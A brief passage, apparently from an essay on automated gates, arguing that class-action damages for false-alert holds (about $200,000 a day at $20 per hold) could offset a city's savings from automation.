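Even against a city, a few lost minutes are worth too little for one person to sue over, but a class action could make a suit worthwhile. If a court found the holds unlawful and a jury valued each one at $20, the hypothetical gates' 9,999 false alerts would cost the city about $200,000 a day. Damages that large would offset some of the savings from automation.
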